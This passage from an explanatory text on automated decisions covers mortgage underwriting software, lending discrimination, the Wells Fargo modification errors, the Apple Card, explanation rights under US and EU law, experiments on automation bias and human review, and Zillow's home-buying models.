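Before 1995, underwriters judged each application by hand. They often refused an applicant over one serious weakness, however strong the rest of the file. During the refinancing boom of 1992 and 1993, approved loans took an average of two months to close. Loan Prospector weighed the risk factors together and returned "accept" or "caution" within minutes.

In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn published a direct comparison of Loan Prospector with human underwriters. They took nearly 1,000 mortgages that a major lender had made in 1993 and 1994 and that Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had assessed all of them. The researchers ran the same loans through reconstructed versions of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates,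 Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints the results. In the table, a delinquency rate of 1 is the sample average.

| Who rated the loan "accept" | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Loan Prospector only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Underwriters only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

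The second and third rows matter most, because they contain the loans on which the program and the underwriters disagreed. The loans that only the 1995 version accepted did as well as those that both accepted. The loans that only the underwriters accepted did slightly worse than those that neither accepted.

The underwriters' ratings look even worse when the rows are combined. The loans they accepted had a delinquency rate of 1.03, against 0.96 for the loans they marked for caution, so the ratings did not help predict delinquency in this sample. Loans that the 1995 version marked for caution became delinquent nearly eight times as often as the loans it accepted.

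The 2000 version accepted 87% of the loans, while the underwriters had accepted 52%. The loans it accepted still had a lower delinquency rate, at 0.70, than those the underwriters accepted, whose rate was slightly above average. The 2000 version accepted so many partly because its cut-off was looser than that of the 1995 version, whose accepted loans had a rate of only 0.21.

Freddie Mac had a large interest in this result. It built the system, supplied the data and employed Gates and Zorn. In 1996 it had answered a senator's demand for written assurances that automation would be good for borrowers. The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance said the study could affect new class-action lawsuits against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae.

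The sample is also flawed because it contains only approved loans. It leaves out any hopeless applicants whom the underwriters rightly rejected, and with them the evidence of the underwriters' skill at spotting bad risks. The 1995 version is a fairer test than the 2000 version, whose designers had several more years of defaults to learn from.

Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. A footnote in the 2003 paper implies that about 10% of the borrowers fell 90 days behind. If so, the rate was about 2% for loans that only the 1995 version accepted and 18% for loans that only the underwriters accepted. The result also agrees with most earlier research on formulas and experts.

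Later versions approved more people. Gates and colleagues rescored applications from 2002 and found that the 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households, while the 2002 version accepted 83%. Fannie Mae estimated that automation saved up to $1,500 a loan.

These tests ended in 2002, before American house prices fell. They show that Loan Prospector could rank borrowers from safe to risky, but not that it could predict how many would default in a slump. In the last column of the first table, where defaults double, the ranking is still perfect, but the 8% group starts to lose money and a cut-off of 14.3% on the old estimates is far too lenient. Because two systems set the standard for most lenders, an overly lenient cut-off would apply nearly everywhere at once.

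The government took control of both companies in 2008. Their underwriting systems were only one factor, alongside falling prices and thin capital reserves, and the 2002 comparison does not show how large a factor they were.

### Unequal outcomes

In 2018 and 2019 American lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The automated systems that assess applications are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential regulatory data to measure how differently lenders treated similar applicants.

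Black applicants' credit scores were on average more than 40 points lower than White applicants'. After the researchers adjusted for scores, debts, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and the automated recommendation, the gap in refusals shrank to 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Alicia Munnell and colleagues made similar adjustments for loans in the early 1990s and found a gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

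Even the remaining gap may not all be discrimination. Lenders often set stricter standards than the automated systems recommend, and may consider facts missing from the data, such as savings. The lenders that were strictest with White applicants had the widest racial gaps, and the most lenient had almost none, as one would expect if missing facts explained much of the difference. Automation probably contributed to the improvement since the 1990s, but Bhutta and colleagues attribute it to better compliance with fair lending law, and their data cannot separate the two. They also found that minority borrowers who got a loan received poorer service.

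All of this assumes that credit scores measure risk fairly, which there is good reason to question. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically under-served. The imprecision came mainly from thin credit files, which contain little information, and not from leaving race out of the formula.

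Imprecision can hurt people even if the score is right on average. Suppose two applicants have thin credit files. One has a 4% chance of default and the other 28%, but nothing in the files distinguishes them, so the model gives both 16%. The model would pass a test of average accuracy. But a lender with a cut-off of 14.3% would refuse both, including the safer applicant, on whom it could have expected to make $72. A better formula applied to the same files would not help that applicant, but a record of rent payments might.

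Approved borrowers may also pay different interest rates. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared rates on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had packaged into securities or that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had insured. Lenders carry little of the default risk on such loans, so default risk cannot easily justify different rates. Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly more than others of equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total.

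Financial technology companies, which do most of their lending online, had gaps about as large on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller gaps on some FHA loans. Removing the loan officer evidently did not eliminate the gaps. A plausible explanation is that lenders charge more where borrowers compare fewer offers, and software can do this as well as a salesperson can. Bhutta and colleagues put the unexplained difference at only $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

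More powerful models could widen differences in what borrowers pay. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions of mortgage default from traditional formulas and from machine learning, which can fit much more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

A flexible model might widen racial gaps in interest rates by working out an applicant's race from permitted facts, or by finding real differences in risk that a cruder formula had blurred. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mostly to real differences in risk. A ban on using race would therefore leave most of the effect in place, even if lenders obeyed it strictly. But Bhutta and colleagues read the same research as showing that such models could slightly narrow the gap in refusals.

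### Wells Fargo's attorney fees

When borrowers fell behind on their mortgages, Wells Fargo used software to work out whether they qualified for a modification, which means easier terms that let them stay in the house. The calculation included attorneys' fees, and an error in the formulas made those fees too high. As a result, the software found that some borrowers didn't qualify when they should have.

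Wells Fargo disclosed the error in August 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that in November the bank raised its count of wrongly refused customers to 870, about 545 of whom had lost their homes. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) gives a larger total of about 3,200 mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and refers to $77.2 million in compensation.

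The bank had noticed the problem in late 2013. It concluded that the inflated fees did not affect anyone's chance of a modification, and tried to correct them. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers who qualified.

An inflated fee changes the result only for borrowers close to the cutoff, so most decisions would have been right and anyone glancing at the output would have noticed nothing odd. The bank could have rerun the refused cases with the correct fees and counted how many results changed, and if it did this in 2013, it did it badly.

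The borrowers could not have found the fault themselves, because each saw only one refusal and had no correct calculation to compare it with. The same order describes another error, from 2013 to 2018, in which Wells Fargo mistakenly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so never considered them for modifications. A borrower could have corrected that mistake in one telephone call if anyone had told them about it.

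More than 500 people who had lost their homes sued. Wells Fargo accepted that it should have offered them loan modifications but denied breaking any law. In October 2020 a judge approved a settlement of $18.5 million, according to *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*, a page by the borrowers' lawyers, Gibbs Mura. That averages less than $37,000 per home before legal fees.

### The Apple Card

The Apple Card drew public complaints within three months of its launch in August 2019. Apple marketed the credit card, and Goldman Sachs decided who got one and on what terms. In November a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed the algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's founders then described a similar gap between his own limit and his wife's.

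The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of neutral-looking policies with an unlawfully unequal effect.

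Couples who shared their money could have different credit histories. Often only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The model scored each spouse's file separately, in line with the bank's policy.

This is good evidence that Goldman Sachs treated similar files alike. It does not show that women as a group received the same limits as men, because comparing people with equivalent files leaves out any differences between men's and women's files. A wife will look like an inexperienced borrower if every loan is in her husband's name. The regulator accepted this, and called unequal access to credit a systemic problem that its findings did not disprove.

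The regulator was more critical of how the bank treated its customers. When the regulator asked, Goldman Sachs could explain every disputed decision, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments, but it had not given customers these explanations. It also made cardholders wait six months before appealing against their credit limit. After the publicity, it dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', which suggests that nobody had thought the original limits were worth defending.

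Complaints were a poor guide to error in both cases. Apple Card customers could compare two credit limits and see a difference, but it turned out to have a lawful explanation. Wells Fargo's borrowers had a real grievance for years but no way to detect it.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to respond within 30 days of a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must be the ones the scoring system actually used, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to repayment. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

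A score is a single number, so the lender needs a method for identifying the reasons behind it, and the commentary accepts several. For example, the lender may look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average applicant, or with applicants who only just passed.

Suppose the customer in the earlier example has now missed one payment and applies for a loan to buy the $1,900 television. The lender uses the same formula and 5% cut-off. The formula adds 0.5 to the score for each month's worth of spending that the television costs, and 1.2 for each missed payment. The estimated chance of default is 8.1%, so the lender refuses the loan. The averages in the table are invented.

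| Compared with | Their average price, in months of spending | Their average missed payments | Extra risk points from the price | Extra risk points from the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Applicants who just passed | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The main reason is the size of the purchase under the first method and the missed payment under the second. A lender could honestly give either. A lender with two factors can state both, but one with several hundred has to choose which to report, and the method it uses can determine which reasons the applicant is told. The problem is worse in a machine learning model, where the effect of one fact may depend on many others.

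In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the view that a lender may not use a model, however complex, if the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for the model's refusals. That is the right reading, because the rule makes no exception for complicated formulas. The rule still does not cover people like those who complained about the Apple Card, because a customer who accepts a card with a disappointing limit has not been refused credit, so the lender owes no explanation.

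### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

European law regulates the automated processing of personal data, whether or not a refusal follows. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them only with safeguards, and only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Credit agencies argued that they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

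The EU's Court of Justice rejected that answer in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a customer a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants would be left unprotected, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score. The Court therefore looked at who makes the decision in practice rather than on paper. It did not define "strongly", so it is open to argument whether the ruling covers a lender that also considers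 income or an existing account.

In a second ruling, in February 2025, the Court considered the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

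The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For the television loan, the lender could say that it would have approved the application if the customer had not missed a payment, or if the price had been below about $1,480. This is more useful to the customer than the formula, and it avoids the awkward choice of which reason to put first. It would also expose some errors, since a customer who had never missed a payment would know that the record was wrong.

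New consumer credit rules have applied in the EU since 20 November 2026, under Directive 2023/2225. They cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, Article 18 lets the consumer ask for a person to intervene, explain the assessment, hear the consumer's point of view and review the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer if it used automated processing, and how to contest the result.

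The word "involves" makes this right broader than the GDPR's, because the applicant no longer has to show that the machine decided alone. It is too early to know how well the reviews work. A reviewer with only the same file and formula will nearly always reach the same answer, so the right should help most when the file contains a mistake or leaves out something important.

The EU's AI Act would put duties on lenders and their suppliers before anyone applies for credit. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act names automation bias as something these overseers must be able to guard against. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them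 to 2 December 2027.

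## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

European lending law and the AI Act both rely on a person to correct the machine. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this. They distinguish two kinds of automation bias error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a clerk accepts a stolen card because no warning appeared.

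### The simulated flights

In the late 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured both errors in an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick and pressing buttons when the aircraft passed marked points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every error by looking at the screen.

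Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student obeyed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 without it. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid that erred on more than about a fifth of events would have lowered their score, if they had followed it as readily. Their score was close to the aid's own 88 out of 100, so their checking added almost nothing.

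Blind faith does not explain this, since the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it erred more often obeyed fewer wrong instructions, but checking took attention away from the joystick. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both experts and novices, and simple practice did not prevent it.

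Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The researchers then either withdrew the aid or made it give a wrong answer. Withdrawing the aid reduced accuracy modestly, and the wrong answer reduced accuracy much more.

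One objection to these experiments is that students and paid online workers have little reason to check the machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all gave experts a task that suited their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the task.

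However, wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

### Too little trust

People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm's earlier forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

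Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the evidence for aversion comes largely from studies in which people had just seen an algorithm err or were judging matters of taste, such as films and jokes. People seem willing to prefer an unfamiliar algorithm's advice to a stranger's, but less willing to prefer it to their own judgement or to forgive the algorithm's mistakes.

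Skitka's students had been warned about errors but followed the aid anyway, probably because they faced a different kind of decision from Dietvorst's participants. Those participants made one deliberate choice about which forecaster to rely on, whereas the students made a hundred quick decisions while doing something else. The same company could therefore have both problems if its managers reject a good model after one embarrassing mistake and its clerks barely check the model they use.

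### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

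Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often when the adviser was said to be well tested. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it too much.

The curve fits that idea, but it is shallow. Changing an answer is also not necessarily automation bias, because people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, hardly better than tossing a coin.

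Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets also responded more to whether the adviser had been well tested. Military education may explain the difference, but the comparison can't show that it does, because the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

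Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful, because many of the "rejections" were probably cases in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice.

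### A person and a machine together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

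The combination of person and machine beat both by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but did 0.54 worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. One set of experiments shows this pattern with a machine that was 73% accurate at two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the machine's help, which was still below the machine's own accuracy. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help.

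Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. People and machines together lost 0.27 when choosing between fixed options. They gained 0.19 when creating content such as text or images, although that gain could be due to chance.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because picking the better of two noisy scores after seeing both tends to overstate the true performance. But that can't easily explain a loss as large as 0.54.

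The result has held up with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so there is no sign that the loss has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

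A 2024 medical trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, shows that much of a language model's ability can go unused. Of the fifty physicians who worked through written cases, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

### Confident answers from a chatbot

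Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly but confidently. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the experiments, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) says that access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although it was wrong about half the time.

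Deferring to a chatbot can be sensible, though Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender". On their figures, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise average accuracy, and current models do far better on such puzzles. More worryingly, people followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, so they added little as a check.

Another 2026 experiment avoided the objection by using a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people answered 27% of the questions correctly on their own and 9% with the model's advice. The share willing to admit they did not know fell from 44% to 3%.

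### Reviewers and discrimination

European rules also expect human reviewers to prevent discrimination. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether they do, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

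The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because they adjusted its advice towards their own preferences.

The generic model was also more accurate than the other in the researchers' tests, at about 92% against 85%, so following it could have paid better. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. A bank that wants reviewers to reject profitable but discriminatory advice evidently has to tell them to do so, and fixing the model first would be safer.

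### When review makes matters worse

A reviewer can correct the machine's errors but can also spoil its correct results. Let e be the share of cases in which the model errs, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct advice that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases, and its reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct advice. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 500 errors. The reviewer catches 200 of them and leaves 300, but also wrongly overrides 285 of the 9,500 correct pieces of advice. Review therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

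| Model errs | Reviewer catches | Reviewer wrongly overrides | Final error rate | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% | Worse |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 4.85% | Slightly better |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% | Better |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 14.4% | Better |
| 1% | 40% | 3% | 3.57% | Much worse |
| 1% | 100% | 3% | 2.97% | Much worse |

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct answers helps only if the model errs in more than about 7% of cases. A bank could benefit from this reviewer for years, then install a better model and find that the same person now adds errors. If the model errs 1% of the time, even a reviewer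 who catches every error would nearly triple the error rate by wrongly overriding 3% of correct answers.

A 40% catch rate is higher than either of these experiments found. Skitka's students resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of the wrong advice and 7% of the right advice, so their review would help only if the chatbot erred in more than about 27% of cases. Even that assumes they found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong one.

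The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they seldom do equal harm. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the reviewer in the first row reduces the total harm by about a third, despite increasing the number of errors. For example, a bank loses much less by delaying a genuine payment for an hour than by releasing a fraudulent one.

The bank could also treat an objection as a reason to look again rather than as the final decision. The reviewer in the first row objects to 485 cases in 10,000 and is right about 200 of them, or 41%. That is too low to justify overturning the model each time, but easily high enough to justify examining those 485 cases more closely.

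### Remedies that researchers have tested

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so an employer should be able to reduce it. Simple instructions, however, have done little to help. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, with an aid that again made six errors of each kind. Working in pairs made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students told they must verify every instruction did not do significantly better than those told they could.

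The only thing that helped was teaching students about the two errors and how to avoid them. They then obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. This makes sense, because an instruction prompts a person to check it, and an unannounced event comes with no such prompt.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to accept a correct one from the machine, so they would reject more of its correct recommendations as well as catching more of its errors. The method suits reviewers who are good at the task, and it takes longer because they have to do the work themselves.

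Explanations help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can quickly check a cited payment record, but a fluent argument may take as long to assess as the original question. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a language model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers. The 2024 meta-analysis found no average benefit from explanations. The 2026 one found larger improvements over people working alone when explanations were given, but could not show that the explanations caused them.

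When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the experiment with the usually wrong model, payment alone raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% people achieved without the model.

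The evidence for giving people more time is weaker. Shaw and Nave found that time pressure lowered accuracy, but people without it still followed wrong answers. Given the 2010 review's findings on divided attention, removing competing tasks may help people more than giving them more time.

Feedback is hard to provide at work, where the right answer may not emerge for years. An employer can get round this by planting cases with known answers and deliberately wrong advice. The evidence for this practice is mostly indirect. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Planted errors would also let an employer measure how often reviewers catch wrong advice, and ordinary cases with known answers would show how often they override correct advice. Reviewers who see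 the machine fail may stop trusting it when it is right, as Dietvorst's participants did, so they need to be told afterwards which errors were planted.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people who trust a good model too little are more willing to use it when they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A tight limit on the adjustment keeps most of the model's accuracy and still gives the person some say.

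Employers can also give the person and the machine different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, too few to show a reliable gain. The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the machine did better alone, though these experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Citibank's telex system divided the work this way in 1985.

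## Company decisions by model, from Zillow to language models

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, also began by dividing the work between people and machines. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. A model estimated each home's value, a pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and other models used the adjusted figure to set an offer. Zillow closed the business in November 2021, after paying more for thousands of homes than it expected to sell them for.

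### How Zillow set its offers

The first estimate was the Zestimate, which Zillow had published for American homes since 2006. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises a complaint by Zillow's investors that describes the other steps. An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask for an offer. Zillow then sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the figure, and computer models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The offer was therefore partly a forecast, and Zillow had to look about six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

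In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some areas, without a pricing expert. In June it moved the Zestimate to a neural network so that it would follow market trends more quickly. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes already listed for sale and 7.26% for unlisted homes. Half of the estimates for unlisted homes were therefore off by more than 7.26%, or about $28,000 on a home worth $387,600, the average price at which Zillow resold homes that year.

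An error of that size does little harm to an owner who is only curious. It is more serious for a buyer, because the owner decides which offers to accept.

### Owners accept the offers that are too high

Suppose a company's offers are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 5%, so about two-thirds of them fall within 5% of the home's true value. Two owners each know their home is worth $400,000. The company offers one $380,000 and the other $420,000. In a test of the model, these errors average to zero. But the first owner refuses and the second accepts, so the company buys only the second home and overpays by $20,000.

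If the errors follow a bell curve and every owner sells only when the offer exceeds the home's value, then:

average overpayment = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ π) ≈ 5% × 0.8 = 4%

The company overpays by an average of $16,000 on each $400,000 home, although its model has no bias at all.

Real owners are less well informed, and many will accept less than full value for a quick, certain sale. A home-buying company depends on those owners. The table shows how much difference they make, and what happens when the company raises or lowers all its offers.

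| Average offer | Standard deviation | Lowest offer owners accept | Share of offers accepted | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the home's value | 5% | Full value | 50% | 4.0% too high |
| Equal to the home's value | 10% | Full value | 50% | 8.0% too high |
| 5% below value | 5% | Full value | 16% | 2.6% too high |
| 5% below value | 5% | 95% of value | 50% | 1.0% below value |
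| 1% above value | 5% | 95% of value | 88% | 2.1% too high |

Lower offers alone don't solve the problem. In the third row the company still overpays, and it buys only a third as many homes as in the first. The fourth row describes a workable business, though the 1% discount has to cover repairs and selling costs unless the company also charges a fee. In the last row the company raises the fourth row's offers by 6 percentage points, buys 77% more homes and overpays for them.

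The Zestimate's median error for unlisted homes corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 11%, slightly larger than in the second row. Zillow offers that an expert had adjusted should have been more accurate than the Zestimate, so removing the expert saved time but probably made the selection problem worse.

Zillow could have measured the cost of this selection by comparing what it paid for homes with their resale prices. It could then have lowered its offers, or concluded that too few owners would accept lower ones. Selection had affected the business from the start, so it can't by itself explain why results collapsed within a few months.

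### What changed in 2021

Zillow's managers wanted to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter of 2021 they gained 5.76%, largely because house prices were rising. By November they expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter, according to that month's earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021).

In their complaint, the investors blame a change of policy. Rich Barton, who had returned as chief executive in 2019, wanted Zillow to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month by 2024, but in early 2021 the company was behind. Its staff had concluded that the models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, managers then added "overlays" to the offers, raising them by an average of 4% to 8% over the summer. According to a later court order, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition,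 the increases were up to 7% and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

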